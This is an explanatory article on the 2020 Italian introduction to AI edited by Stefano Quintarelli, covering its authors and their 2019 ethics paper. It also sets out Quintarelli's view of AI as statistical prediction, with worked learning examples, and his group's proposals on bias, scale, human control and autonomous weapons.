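# "Intelligenza artificiale" (2020), edited by Stefano Quintarelli

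## The book, its authors and its reception

*Intelligenza artificiale. Cos'è davvero, come funziona, che effetti avrà* is a 138-page Italian introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. The subtitle translates as "what it really is, how it works, what effects it will have". The term "artificial intelligence" refers to computer systems that do tasks such as recognising a face, predicting a price or writing a text, though people disagree about whether the word "intelligence" fits such systems. The Turin publisher Bollati Boringhieri released the book in 2020. Stefano Quintarelli, a computer scientist and entrepreneur from Verona, edited it, and Piero Angela, for decades the best-known science presenter on Italian television, wrote the preface.

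These details appear in Biblioteca cantonale Bellinzona's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2022), a reading list from a public library in Italian-speaking Switzerland. The library's entry names only one author, Francesco Corea, followed by "et al." The full credits are in the listing of *Intelligenza artificiale*, by Quintarelli, Ferrauto and colleagues, on the bookselling and course site OpenCourser. It credits the texts to Corea, Claudia Giulia Ferrauto, Fabio Fossa, Andrea Loreggia, Quintarelli himself and Salvatore Sapienza. Ferrauto is also credited with *cura redazionale*, which in Italian publishing usually means preparing a text for print, while Quintarelli, as *curatore*, was responsible for the whole volume. The six names are in alphabetical order, which doesn't indicate how much each person wrote, and neither record shows who wrote which chapters.

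The word *davvero* ("really") in the subtitle suggests that the authors wanted to correct a popular misconception. Quintarelli had publicly corrected one in December 2019, when he told students at LIUC, a university in Castellanza near Milan, that AI does many useful things but is not intelligence (VareseNews, *L'intelligenza artificiale fa tante cose ma non chiamatela intelligenza*, 2019).

### Stefano Quintarelli

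Quintarelli, born in 1965, came to the subject from the internet business rather than from AI research. According to *Giuseppe Stefano Quintarelli*, a profile by ASFOR, an Italian association for management education, he founded the country's first business internet provider to list on the stock market. He was also a founder of Clusit, the Italian association for information security, and chaired AIIP, the trade association of internet providers. He later became chief information officer of Gruppo 24 Ore, which publishes the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The ASFOR profile also lists him as a professor of information systems, network services and security.

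He then went into politics and sat in the Chamber of Deputies in the 2013–2018 parliament, at first with Scelta Civica, the centrist party that Mario Monti had founded. He also worked on the Chamber's commission on internet rights. His best-known bill, from 2015, concerned "device neutrality", roughly the principle that people should be free to choose the software on their own phones and computers. It went through several votes in the Chamber and stalled in the Senate in 2017. The title of a video on the news aggregator Zazoom credits Quintarelli with devising SPID, the digital identity that Italian citizens use to log in to public services.

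Quintarelli chaired the steering committee (*comitato di indirizzo*) of the Agency for Digital Italy (AGID), the government body in charge of putting public administration online. He never ran the agency, but short biographies tend to inflate his role, and some call him its president, or its chairman from 2014 to 2021. The ministerial decree on AGID's site set up the committee for three years and named him its chair. When the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, announced the appointments in July 2014, Alessandra Poggiani became the agency's head, as director general, and Quintarelli became chair of the committee, according to *Alessandra Poggiani è il nuovo direttore generale dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale*, a news item on the site of SIVeMP Veneto, a union of public-sector veterinarians. VareseNews still listed him as the committee's chair in December 2019, more than five years after Renzi's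 announcement, so the government had presumably renewed the mandate.

Quintarelli's most important appointment for a book on AI was to the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), which the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise it on its AI strategy. The European Commission's *Minutes of the AI HLG 1st meeting on 27th June 2018* (2018) lists him among eight members who sent apologies. In its first year the group wrote two documents, which the European Commission summarises on its website. The first, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, sets out seven requirements that an AI system should meet to be considered trustworthy. The second makes 33 recommendations on policy and investment. Because the group had 52 members, the guidelines are poor evidence of what any one of them thought. They do show that, in the year before the book, Quintarelli was part of a debate among lawyers, philosophers,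 company representatives and computer scientists about rules for systems already in use.

According to VareseNews, he was also on the leadership council of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN initiative that promotes the Sustainable Development Goals. Member states adopted these targets on issues such as poverty, inequality and education in 2015. The goals also appear in his work with his co-authors.

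### The other authors and the 2019 ethics paper

Five of the book's six contributors, all except Ferrauto, had already written an article together. *Una prospettiva etica sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Quintarelli, Corea and colleagues, 2019) lists principles, rights and recommendations for people who develop and use AI. It appeared in the third 2019 issue of *BioLaw Journal*, an Italian journal on law and the life sciences.

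The article is also the best evidence of where the contributors worked around the time of the book. In 2019 Corea, who wrote about data and the business uses of AI, was at Ca' Foscari University in Venice. Fossa, a philosopher, was at the University of Turin; the year after the book he co-edited *Automi e persone*, an introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics. Loreggia, a computer scientist, was at the University of Padua. Sapienza, a lawyer, worked on law and technology at CIRSFID, the University of Bologna's centre for legal philosophy and legal informatics. Quintarelli, the editor, came from business and politics and gave his affiliation as the Associazione Copernicani, a civic association. Their backgrounds are more varied than in most introductions to AI, which may explain why the book's subtitle gives as much room to effects as to mechanism.

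Corea, Fossa, Loreggia and Sapienza drafted the article under Quintarelli's supervision. They took eight earlier documents into account, including the Asilomar principles of 2017 (guidelines for AI research drawn up by academics and practitioners), the French government's Villani report of 2018, a House of Lords study of AI in the United Kingdom, and the HLEG's guidelines, published the same year as the article. Its foundations are four texts that are not about AI: the Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Italian constitution. From these they derived values, then rights, then practical obligations. Quintarelli's ties to the HLEG and the UN network are both visible in these sources, though any Italian group writing on AI ethics in 2019 might well have picked the same texts.

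The five members of the group settled disagreements by including a statement only if none of them had a significant objection to it. They call this *metodo del consenso* and add the English word "consent" in brackets, probably because *consenso* can also mean consensus, which would require everyone to agree. Under consent, a statement can pass with only one enthusiastic supporter, as long as nobody finds it unacceptable. Quintarelli and colleagues state that the members support the document as a whole but do not necessarily share every claim in it. Readers therefore cannot take a single line from the article as the considered view of any one member, such as Fossa or Quintarelli.

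Four professors then reviewed the manuscript under their own names, and the group revised the text in response to their comments. Maria Chiara Carrozza is a roboticist and former education minister who had published her own short book on robots in 2017. Monica Palmirani works on legal informatics at Bologna, which is also co-author Sapienza's university. Carlo Casonato is a constitutional lawyer at Trento. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, sat on the HLEG with Quintarelli and in 2019 published *Il confine del futuro*, a book for general readers on whether people can trust AI. All four were well qualified, but they were also colleagues, at least two of them close ones, and a named review by colleagues is less demanding than an anonymous one.

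The book is probably linked to the article, since they share authors and the article's subject would belong under the third question in the book's subtitle. But there are reasons to doubt that the book is a popular version of the article. The first two questions are about the technology itself, which a paper on principles and rights has little cause to explain. A sixth author and a television presenter had also joined by the time of the book, and there is no sign that the group wrote it by the consent rule. The article and the reports of Quintarelli's talks are good evidence only of what these people were thinking just before 2020.

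### Piero Angela's preface

Piero Angela (1928–2022) was a journalist at RAI, the Italian public broadcaster. In 1981 he launched *Quark*, a science programme that, with its successor *Superquark*, stayed on air for the rest of his life. He also helped found CICAP, a committee that investigates claims of the paranormal. His was the name on the cover that most Italian readers in 2020 already knew, and they would have taken it as a sign that they could follow the book without scientific training.

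It was his second preface to a book on AI in about two years. In 2018 he had written one for *Intelligenza artificiale: nel futuro c'è ancora posto per noi?* by Lorenzo Pinna, a science journalist who had long worked with him on television. Pinna's subtitle, "is there still room for us in the future?", is a more anxious question than any of the three that Quintarelli's group chose.

### Books on AI in Italian around 2020

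In November 2022, the Biblioteca cantonale Bellinzona compiled a list of the books on AI and its social aspects that readers could borrow in the canton of Ticino, to accompany a lecture by the computer scientist Nello Cristianini. The list gives a fair picture of what the group was competing with. Ten of the books date from 2020, and three of those have *Intelligenza artificiale* as the main title: Quintarelli's, a book by Alessandro Longo and Guido Scorza on lives, rights and freedoms, and the *For Dummies* guide by Luca Massaron and John Paul Mueller. Readers therefore need the subtitle to find Quintarelli's book.

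The book's length and questions were common too. Silvio Hénin's *AI: intelligenza artificiale tra incubo e sogno* (2019) has 142 pages, Rossi's book has 124, and Guglielmo Tamburrini's 2020 book on the ethics of machines has 151. Hénin's publisher, Hoepli, promotes his book by asking whether "intelligent" devices really are intelligent, what intelligence is, and whether AI will do us good or harm. These questions are close to those on Quintarelli's cover. Hoepli also advertised a 2020 introduction as an account of what AI is and what it is not. If Quintarelli's book stood out among these, it was for its mixed team of authors, since most of the others have one or two.

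It stands out more clearly on its own publisher's list. Bellinzona has seven Bollati Boringhieri titles from 2010 onwards, and the other six are all translations. They include a collection of Alan Turing's papers on machine intelligence (2015) and three books with very large claims:

- Pedro Domingos, in *L'algoritmo definitivo* (2016), looks for a single learning method that could in principle extract all knowledge from data.
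- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligenza* (2018 in the library's edition) is a 522-page argument that machines far more capable than people could end human control of the future, and perhaps humanity with it.
- James Lovelock, in *Novacene* (2020), expects hyperintelligent machines to succeed us as the planet's leading thinkers and is fairly cheerful about it.

Next to these, a book by Italian authors that offers to explain what AI "really" is looks like a deliberate change of register, though the contrast may not have been planned, since *Novacene* came out in the same year. In September 2026 Quintarelli was at the Pordenonelegge book festival with a new title from Bollati Boringhieri, *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The artificial intelligence bubble"), as Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale l' imprenditore Stefano Quintarelli* (2026) reported from the *Corriere del Veneto*.

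### Reception

A few web searches found no review of the 2020 book, which is too little to show either that it did well or that readers ignored it. The limited evidence available concerns where people could find it. In November 2022, three Ticino libraries, in Chiasso, Locarno and Lugano, had copies on open shelves. That was ordinary for the region, where Bostrom's book was also in three libraries, Domingos's in two and Lovelock's in four. The book's place on the Bellinzona list does not amount to a recommendation, because the list also includes manuals for building robots at home.

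Academic citations are no better a guide. The University of Bologna's record of the 2019 article by Quintarelli and colleagues shows three citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, but those are citations of the article, not the book. A short book for the general public would rarely collect many.

The book is still sold in electronic form by shops including Barnes & Noble. The Bellinzona library compiled its list in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of the titles on it from 2020 to 2022 mentions chatbots or language models. On the Barnes & Noble page, however, the book appears between a guide to asking ChatGPT the right question and a manual for OpenAI's models.

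## Artificial intelligence as statistical prediction

In the months before the book came out, Quintarelli told audiences that AI is mostly prediction from data. VareseNews reported on his lecture at LIUC, which moved from ordinary programming to machine learning, and the 2019 ethics paper states the same idea more carefully. The book's explanation may differ, or one of the other authors may have written it.

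### Rules written by people and models distilled from data

Ordinary software is deterministic. People write its rules, and the same input always gives the same output. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by an hourly rate. Quintarelli and colleagues contrast this with software that applies statistical models "distilled" from data. A statistical model is a formula whose numbers come from examples instead of a programmer, and its answers are only probable. Machine learning is the automatic procedure that sets those numbers.

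"Intelligenza artificiale" argues that the change matters because it makes perception and classification possible for computers. A programmer can describe a handwritten seven as a horizontal stroke joined to another that slopes down to the left. But many Italians put a bar through the middle, some people curve the top, and a one with a long upstroke looks much the same. Every exception needs another rule. People can't write down how they recognise a seven, let alone a face, because they do it without knowing how. To build a statistical model, developers instead collect thousands of labelled images, and the learning procedure finds numbers that turn the brightness of each pixel into a score for each digit. Many of the uses Quintarelli listed at LIUC are of this kind, such as catching spam, spotting faulty products and recognising people on video.

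Statistical prediction produces a certain number of errors. A spam filter, for example, calculates only the probability that a message is spam, say 0.9, and moves the message to the junk folder if that probability is above a threshold somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more spam but also sends more real mail to the junk folder.

Quintarelli and colleagues contrast AI systems with a speed camera. A properly configured and certified camera detects a driver who exceeds the limit, and the driver is presumed guilty unless an appeal succeeds. An AI system in perfect working order might still be wrong 2% of the time. They don't think "mistakes" is the right word for these wrong results, since nothing has malfunctioned. They attribute them to bias in the training data and to the statistical nature of the system.

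"Intelligenza artificiale" also calls AI systems "non-deterministic", which is a bit loose. A trained model with fixed numbers will normally give the same output for the same input, as a speed camera does, but that output may be wrong. (Chatbots vary their answers largely because developers have them pick at random among likely words.) The camera can also be wrong, so Italian law takes 5% off its reading, with a minimum deduction of 5 km/h. The more important difference is that legislators wrote the rule the camera applies, so a driver can contest each step of it, whereas nobody wrote the rule inside a statistical model, and it may be very hard to find the step at which a particular case went wrong.

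### Learning as error reduction

Making a good predictive model, Quintarelli told the students, means "minimizzare la distanza tra il modello stesso e la realtà", or minimising the distance between the model and reality. To turn this into something a computer can do, developers have to choose a measure of distance. A common choice is the mean squared error. For each example, the computer subtracts the model's prediction from the true value and squares the result, and then it averages the squares. Learning means choosing the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the formula, that make this average as small as possible:

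$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_w(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *x* is the information about an example, *y* is its true value, and *f* is the prediction the model makes with parameters *w*. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. It also makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

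In an example with invented prices, a flat of 50 square metres costs 100 thousand euros and one of 100 square metres costs 220 thousand. The model is price = *w* × size, where the single parameter *w* is the price per square metre in thousands of euros. The computer starts from an arbitrary value of *w*, such as 2, and improves it.

| *w* | Error on the 50 m² flat | Error on the 100 m² flat | Sum of squared errors |
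|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 2.08 | −4 | 12 | 160 |
| 2.12 | −6 | 8 | 100 |
| 2.14 | −7 | 6 | 85 |
| 2.16 | −8 | 4 | 80 |
| 2.20 | −10 | 0 | 100 |

At each step the computer calculates which way to change *w* to reduce the total error, and how steeply the error falls in that direction, then moves *w* that way. With the step size used here, every move halves the remaining distance to 2.16, so the sequence begins 2, 2.08, 2.12, 2.14. Beyond 2.16 the error rises again. This model is small enough to solve directly with algebra. The sum of squared errors is 12,500*w*² − 54,000*w* + 58,400, which is lowest at *w* = 2.16. Large models can't be solved this way, so they need the steps.

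The best value of *w* gets both prices wrong, even though *w* = 2 gets the small flat's price exactly right. The two flats have different prices per square metre, which one parameter can't reproduce, so the procedure chooses the value with the smallest total error. With that value, the model predicts that an 80-square-metre flat that wasn't in the data would cost about 173 thousand euros.

The model gets close only to its examples, so "reality" is a generous word. If both flats are in Milan, 2.16 is no guide to prices in a Calabrian village. The model also contains no reason why larger flats cost more. Quintarelli was happy without one. His example at LIUC was the Italian version of "red sky at night", a proverb that predicts good weather. It has an explanation, but he said it was enough for him that the rule works. That is fair up to a point, but if we don't know why a rule works, we can't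 tell in advance where it will fail. The proverb works where weather usually arrives from the west, as in Italy, and is much less use in the tropics, where it often comes from the east.

### What a neural network adds

The flat-price model can only fit a straight line. A neural network combines many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple bent function. One popular function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a network with enough bends can approximate almost any shape.

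Suppose we add one such unit to the example, and its output stays at zero up to 50 square metres and then rises with size. The formula becomes price = 2 × size + 0.4 × (metres above 50), and the error on both flats is now zero. But the new model isn't necessarily better. For a flat of 200 square metres, the straight line predicts 432 thousand euros and the bent one 460 thousand, and two sales are too few to tell which is closer. Models with more parameters generally need more examples, and developers keep some examples out of training to test the model on new cases.

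Training a network follows the same procedure as the table, except that there may be billions of weights to adjust. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This takes a vast number of multiplications, but chips can do many of them at once.

Hardware is therefore important in Quintarelli's short history, in which the theory lay "dormant" for years until new processors revived it. "Dormant" is slightly too strong, since banks were already using networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. But the turning point came with cheaper computing. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a network on more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games, and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.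 Training required the photographs as much as the cards, and the ethics paper credits both data and computing power.

Quintarelli also told the students how signals pass between biological neurons, and added that artificial networks are only mathematical models inspired by them. He had given more detail that June on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre at the Politecnico di Torino. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist, had remarked that 1.5 billion parameters is roughly the number of synapses in a bee's brain. Quintarelli (2019) replied that a single biological neuron is itself an analogue computer, that the cortex does more than pass signals forward and errors back, and that there were no solid hypotheses about how some deeper parts of the brain help to form thoughts. These are good reasons not to judge a network's abilities by its parameter count, but they don't show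 that those abilities are small.

### The case against the word "intelligence"

Quintarelli began his argument at LIUC with how a network works. He said that it finds correlations, and the red-sky example suggests that it can do so without understanding causes. This correctly describes how the flat-price model works, but it is a weaker reason than it seems for withholding the word "intelligence". Farmers and sailors relied on the red-sky proverb for centuries without knowing the physics, and we would not usually call them unintelligent for that.

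He then argued that a network is trained for only one task, so AI "può fare una cosa sola" ("can do only one thing"). This reasonably described most systems companies used in 2019, such as fraud detectors and recommendation engines, but it was already becoming dated. That February, OpenAI had presented GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could summarise, translate and answer questions, mostly badly. Attardi's bee comparison was presumably about this model. The models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and translate with the same weights, so this part of the argument no longer holds.

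Finally, Quintarelli said that people bring emotion, intuition, creativity and the ability to put things in context to a task, and that the very fast machine has none of these. Machines may well lack emotion, but whether intelligence requires it depends on how intelligence is defined. People can test for creativity and a sense of context, at least in part, by looking at the work a machine produces, so the claim that machines lack them could prove false for later machines.

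His worry about the word was also practical. In December 2019 he clipped an article for his blog, *AI Is Not Similar To Human Intelligence. Thinking So Could Be Dangerous*, in which the science writer Elizabeth Fernandez (2019) warns that terms such as "learn" and "neural network" lead people to imagine a toddler or a brain. Names can change what people expect and what they will pay. Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* describes how a soft-drinks company, Long Island Ice Tea, renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017. Its share price soared, although it never did anything with blockchains.

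A few days before the report of the lecture appeared, Quintarelli had proposed replacing the term. On 24 November 2019 he sent the Nexa list a link to a post on his blog, in a message reproduced in Lo Tauro's (2019) reply to the list. He urged readers to "forget the term AI" and to speak instead of "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. The joke name makes a point about language: asking whether an artificial intelligence might one day have feelings sounds deep, while asking the same about a salami does not, although both names refer to the same software. But a silly name can also make a good question sound silly, so the substitution shows how much the name affects people's reactions without settling anything about the systems.

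Angelo Raffaele Meo, a computer scientist in Turin, and Giacomo (2019) were among the first to reply, and both agreed. Giacomo, however, found "Learning" still too human and objected that the things in question are real software, with bugs, rather than algorithms. He suggested keeping the initials but changing the name to "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which is clumsier English but closer to what Quintarelli was teaching at LIUC.

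The name has had modest use since. In *Uomini, dati e SALAMI*, Pievatolo (2024) used it as the ordinary term throughout a talk on AI and research at the State University of Milan, and argued that young people should free themselves from magical thinking before they deal with SALAMI. Quintarelli himself was less strict about the term. In February 2020, Attardi wrote on the Nexa list that a certain predictive neural network could not be called AI in any case. Quintarelli called this a very blunt statement and asked for the reasons (Attardi, 2020, *Infodemia ed Ai*). The book he edited that year is titled *Intelligenza artificiale*, presumably because readers know that term better.

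### Judging a system by what it does

An old reply to all of this is that the mechanism doesn't matter. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, set the aim of building a machine whose behaviour would be called intelligent if a human showed it. By this standard, a chess program is intelligent at chess if we would call its moves intelligent in a person, whether it chooses them by statistics, rules or some other method. Link and Think's *It is written AI but it reads as informatics* (2024) quotes the definition with approval but insists that it describes "as if" intelligence, not real intelligence.

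The "as if" matters a great deal when the question is whether a machine feels pain, because a machine might behave as if it were suffering when it isn't. The distinction is much less important to whether a machine can find fraud or translate a contract, because the result is just as useful either way.

A definition by behaviour also helps keep the standard for intelligence from changing whenever machines meet it. People often stop counting a skill, such as playing chess, as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the "AI effect". VareseNews's account of the lecture describes the boundary of intelligence as constantly shifting. If it is, "AI is not intelligence" could stay true for ever without predicting anything. A more charitable reading of the habit is that we learned from chess programs that a machine can play chess superbly and do nothing else.

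In his preface to Paoletti's *Economia, impresa e umano nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), Quintarelli returned to the subject, quoting the microprocessor pioneer Federico Faggin, who says that machines are better than us only if we consider ourselves machines. He also points out that results need careful reading. OpenAI had announced that its model scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam; according to Quintarelli, an MIT study found that this held only against people who had repeatedly failed, and that the model came near the middle among ordinary candidates. This is a good objection to a particular test, but it accepts the opponents' terms by judging the model on how well it did.

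### "Plausible, not right"

In September 2026, while presenting his book on the AI bubble, Quintarelli said that AI does not give a right answer but a plausible one, according to Zazoom. This is an almost literal description of how language models begin. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. During its basic training, the computer adjusts the network's weights to make the real next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Truth affects the penalty only indirectly, because a model that gives "Rome" a high probability after "the capital of Italy is" will predict Italian texts better.

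A plausible next line in a proof, however, has to meet stricter conditions than one in a horoscope. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Una macchina può pensare?* (2026) describes chatbots as generating each token under constraints of grammar, meaning and use. It presents this as a challenge to the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics use for systems that string likely words together without understanding. Developers also train models further after the basic stage, often by rewarding answers that pass a check, so they are no longer shaped only by the penalty for improbable text.

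In the 2025 preface, Quintarelli cited Tommaso Poggio of MIT and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, to support the view that errors are inherent in large language models. Poggio had called the models fallible by nature and thought that learning from data might already have reached its limits. Pichai had described "hallucinations", the confident falsehoods that models produce, as an unsolved and probably structural problem.

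Even if they are right, the size of the problem depends partly on developers, who can train a model not to answer when its confidence is low. The model then gives fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones.

Quintarelli's remark is much harder to reconcile with results in mathematics. As early as July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system built around a language model, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes its proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so these answers are right. AlphaProof also learned from its own proofs once Lean had accepted them, which is one way around the limits that Poggio saw in learning from data.

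Lean is a deterministic program, which is how a system that produces plausible text can deliver certainty. Suppose that a model's attempts at a problem are correct only 2% of the time, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker rejects every wrong one. After 200 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is about 98%. The checker isn't enough by itself. There are so many possible wrong proofs that random text would practically never contain a right one, so the model's proposals already have to be very good. Guido Vetere, who blogs for *Il Sole 24 Ore*, took up the question of guarantees after discussing a logic problem with Claude Opus 5.5. His *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico* (2026) concludes that a model can offer formal guarantees only if it can come out of its obscurity. "Neurosymbolic" usually refers to combining neural networks with explicit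 symbols and rules.

So Quintarelli's sentence accurately describes how these models start out, but it is a poor guide to what they can achieve. It remains useful for tasks where a model's output can't be checked. In the 2025 preface, he observes that Excel beats anyone at arithmetic, yet nobody would leave it to draw up a company's budget. A 2026 model could write the budget and the spreadsheet could confirm that the columns add up, but the company would not know whether the sales forecast was right until the end of the year.

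## Effects on people and the question of catastrophe

The 2019 ethics paper is the fullest record of how the book's authors, apart from Ferrauto, expected AI to affect people and what they wanted developers and governments to do about it. The book's answer to *che effetti avrà* may differ.

### From dignity to ten obligations

Quintarelli and colleagues sort their principles into three levels. Human dignity, civil liberties and non-discrimination concern the individual. Inclusiveness, lower inequality and social cohesion concern society, while the prevention of harm, peace and justice, and sustainability concern the world. They draw the levels as concentric circles and don't rank them. They derive six rights from these principles: to information, to education, to determine one's own identity, to privacy, to effective protection of one's rights, and to special care for vulnerable people such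 as children and the elderly. In the last part of the paper, they turn the rights into ten obligations.

| Obligation | What the group asks for |
|---|---|
| Trust | Rules, certificates, checks and penalties tied to goals that society has chosen |
| Accessibility | Transparency for experts who check a system's logic, and explanations that users can follow |
| Security | Protection of people, data and equipment, with labels that tell users how safe a system is |
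| Usability | Interfaces that work for disabled people and children and don't disguise the machine as a person |
| Control | Active human participation in the system's decisions |
| Responsibility | A decision in advance about who answers for damage, and never the machine itself |
| Redress | Ways to find and correct wrong decisions, planned from the design stage |
| Data ownership | Transparency and control for users over data about them |
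| Governance | Tests, measurement of wrong predictions and perhaps a public agency |
| Training | Courses for workers, users, companies and decision-makers |

"Intelligenza artificiale" takes from Kant the rule that nobody may treat another person only as a means. It concludes that some technologies seem contrary to dignity, such as those that manipulate users, even for their own good, make very important decisions in ways nobody can understand, or judge a person only by a statistical model of people in general. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because people in the same postcode often default, without considering the applicant's own circumstances.

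Dignity then supports the right to determine one's own identity. Because AI can manipulate choices, people must always be able to know whether they are dealing with a machine, what it is for and what it can do. (Quintarelli still had this worry in September 2026. Zazoom reports that he warned that AI "acts at a precognitive level" without our noticing, and that he signed a declaration in Cannes on the "sovereignty of the mind".) Finally, the obligation of control requires a human being to take an active part in decisions, so that the operator isn't a passive executor and the people affected don't become "mere variables" in a calculation of probabilities.

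The middle step is weak, because knowing that a machine is judging you doesn't give you a human judge. The obligation follows more directly from dignity, or from the right to information, under which people can ask for an entirely human intervention when a decision might seriously affect their lives. The rights serve more to group the obligations than to justify them, and a reader could accept all ten obligations without the derivation. Corea (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless used the same order again, deriving rights from principles and recommendations from rights.

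Human control is also harder to achieve than to require. An operator who must confirm 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The group suggests grading systems by autonomy, as engineers do with self-driving cars, and giving each grade its own legal rules. But in its discussion of security, it wants systems flexible enough to work without someone checking every step, especially where monitoring is very complicated or expensive. Those may be the systems that most need monitoring, and the group doesn't resolve the conflict.

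"Intelligenza artificiale" is more open about how hard it is to assign responsibility. If a doctor distrusts an AI system's recommendation, ignores it and turns out to be wrong, is the doctor liable? The group doubts that any single rule could cover developers, sellers and users in every setting.

### The argument from scale

Most of these obligations would make sense for any powerful bureaucracy, but the group's argument about scale is more specific to the technology. Computers have always been able to repeat a task at almost no extra cost. Statistical models extended this to recognising faces, which people used to do more slowly and at greater expense, so mistakes in face recognition can now spread as widely as the software.

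The group gives the example of police photographs. Officers comparing them by eye could deal with a few tens of thousands of people, while software can search many millions. Suppose a program wrongly reports a match for 0.1% of the people it compares with a suspect. That means 20 innocent people in a collection of 20,000 photographs and 10,000 in a collection of ten million. If the real culprit is in the collection and the program always finds him, the police have one right match among 21 in the first case and one among 10,001 in the second. To get only 20 false matches from the larger collection, developers would have to make the error rate 500 times smaller.

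The best face-recognition programs do have error rates well below 0.1%. But the group's main worry would remain even if the software never made a mistake. The Italian constitution contains *riserve di legge*, clauses that allow only a statute to regulate certain matters, including limits on basic liberties. Its drafters, in 1946 and 1947, could imagine only people doing the checking, and people's slowness was a safeguard nobody had to write down. Software makes it possible to check everyone all the time, so an exceptional measure becomes routine. The group therefore proposes limiting or slowing such systems where their scale does harm.

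How much friction to add is a difficult question, because scale also multiplies benefits. Quintarelli and colleagues cite driver-assistance systems, which they compare to medicines. These systems may cause some fatal accidents while greatly reducing the total. The people who die in those accidents may not be the ones who would have died without the system, so an improvement for society can still be a disaster for an individual. The group wants democratic processes to decide what rate of wrong predictions is acceptable, and wants some systems to be tested before sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 took a similar approach, with stricter duties for riskier systems.

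The same arithmetic applies to a case Quintarelli raised in 2026. According to Zazoom, he said that some people, whom he did not name, were already considering a model to prevent murders. Italy has about 59 million inhabitants and roughly 300 homicides a year. A model that identified every future killer and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would produce about 59,000 false suspects, nearly 200 for each real one.

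For people harmed by such errors, the group proposes "redress by design", meaning that developers should plan the remedy along with the system. Its example is the filters that video platforms use to detect copyright infringement. Heavy fines give platforms a reason to catch every infringement, even if they also block many lawful videos. The group predicts that appeals to a national authority will be too slow or complicated for many users. It suggests that a platform could publish a blocked video immediately if the uploader agrees to attach their identity to it, and leave any dispute to a court.

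This would work well for a holiday video with a song in the background, but it could endanger a whistleblower by making them identifiable as the uploader. Elsewhere in the paper, the group offers a partial solution, a "protected anonymity" that only the courts could lift. It calls this "differential privacy", which is confusing because computer scientists use that term for adding noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

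### Where bias comes from

Wrong predictions don't fall evenly on everyone. The group believes that AI systems inevitably inherit many human biases, and takes from an article by the computer scientist Kristian Hammond a list of five ways in which this happens:

- The data may be incomplete, wrong or badly labelled. A hiring model that learns from a company's past choices will tend to repeat its past preferences.
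- A system may learn from interaction with its users. Twitter users taught Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, to produce Nazi propaganda.
- A system may look for similarity, as its designers intended, and thereby narrow what people see. News feeds that keep offering stories like the last one do this.
- Goals may conflict. A job site that chooses advertisements to attract clicks may end up showing women mainly the jobs that women already tend to hold.
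- Bias may emerge in use, when a system reinforces prejudices or questionable behaviour that people already have.

Although the categories overlap, and a news feed could fit several, they are useful because the remedies differ. Better data might correct the hiring model, but it wouldn't change a news feed that is working as intended. Removing the bias from the feed would reduce the company's income, because companies earn more when people spend longer looking at a screen. The group argues that this incentive pushes companies towards technology that amplifies divisions and stirs up anger.

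Models learn from past data, which may no longer be relevant to the people they're used to judge. The group says this can "crystallise" a society. It also notes that vulnerable people are often statistical outliers. A model can be right about nearly everyone else but badly wrong about them, with little effect on its average score.

### Work and weapons

The group writes that the most feared effect of the digital revolution is perhaps the loss of jobs, along with a shift of income from labour to capital. Automation had already reduced demand for less skilled workers over several decades, and advances in AI and robotics could threaten many more. New jobs may replace the old ones but pay less and offer worse conditions. The group asks governments to soften the effects of mass redundancies and lost skills, prevent a small circle from keeping the productivity gains, and give everyone access to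 retraining. It also treats unemployment as a constitutional matter, because the first article of the Italian constitution founds the republic on work.

At LIUC in December 2019, Quintarelli was more reassuring. He said machines would help where there are large amounts of data, and human beings would be needed "dove ci sarà un'alta attività cognitiva" (where there is a lot of cognitive activity). VareseNews praised the lecture for being concrete on a subject full of catastrophic forecasts about employment and exaggerated hopes. But his distinction has not held, because the models of 2026 do a good deal of programming and mathematics, which involve about as much cognitive activity as any work does. Data and cognition were never really alternatives, since models could learn cognitive work from the enormous quantities of text and code that people had produced. Retraining is a less secure remedy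 if the skills people retrain for may be automated too.

On weapons the group is firmer. AI must not replace human judgement in weapon systems, and it supports a ban on making and using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It then sets six minimum conditions for autonomous systems designed to do physical harm:

- Their purpose is defensive.
- A human being controls them and gives final approval to the decision.
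- They keep records that show who was responsible.
- They can explain their conclusions to the operator.
- The operator can foresee how they will behave.
- Trained, identifiable people use them under a professional code of ethics.

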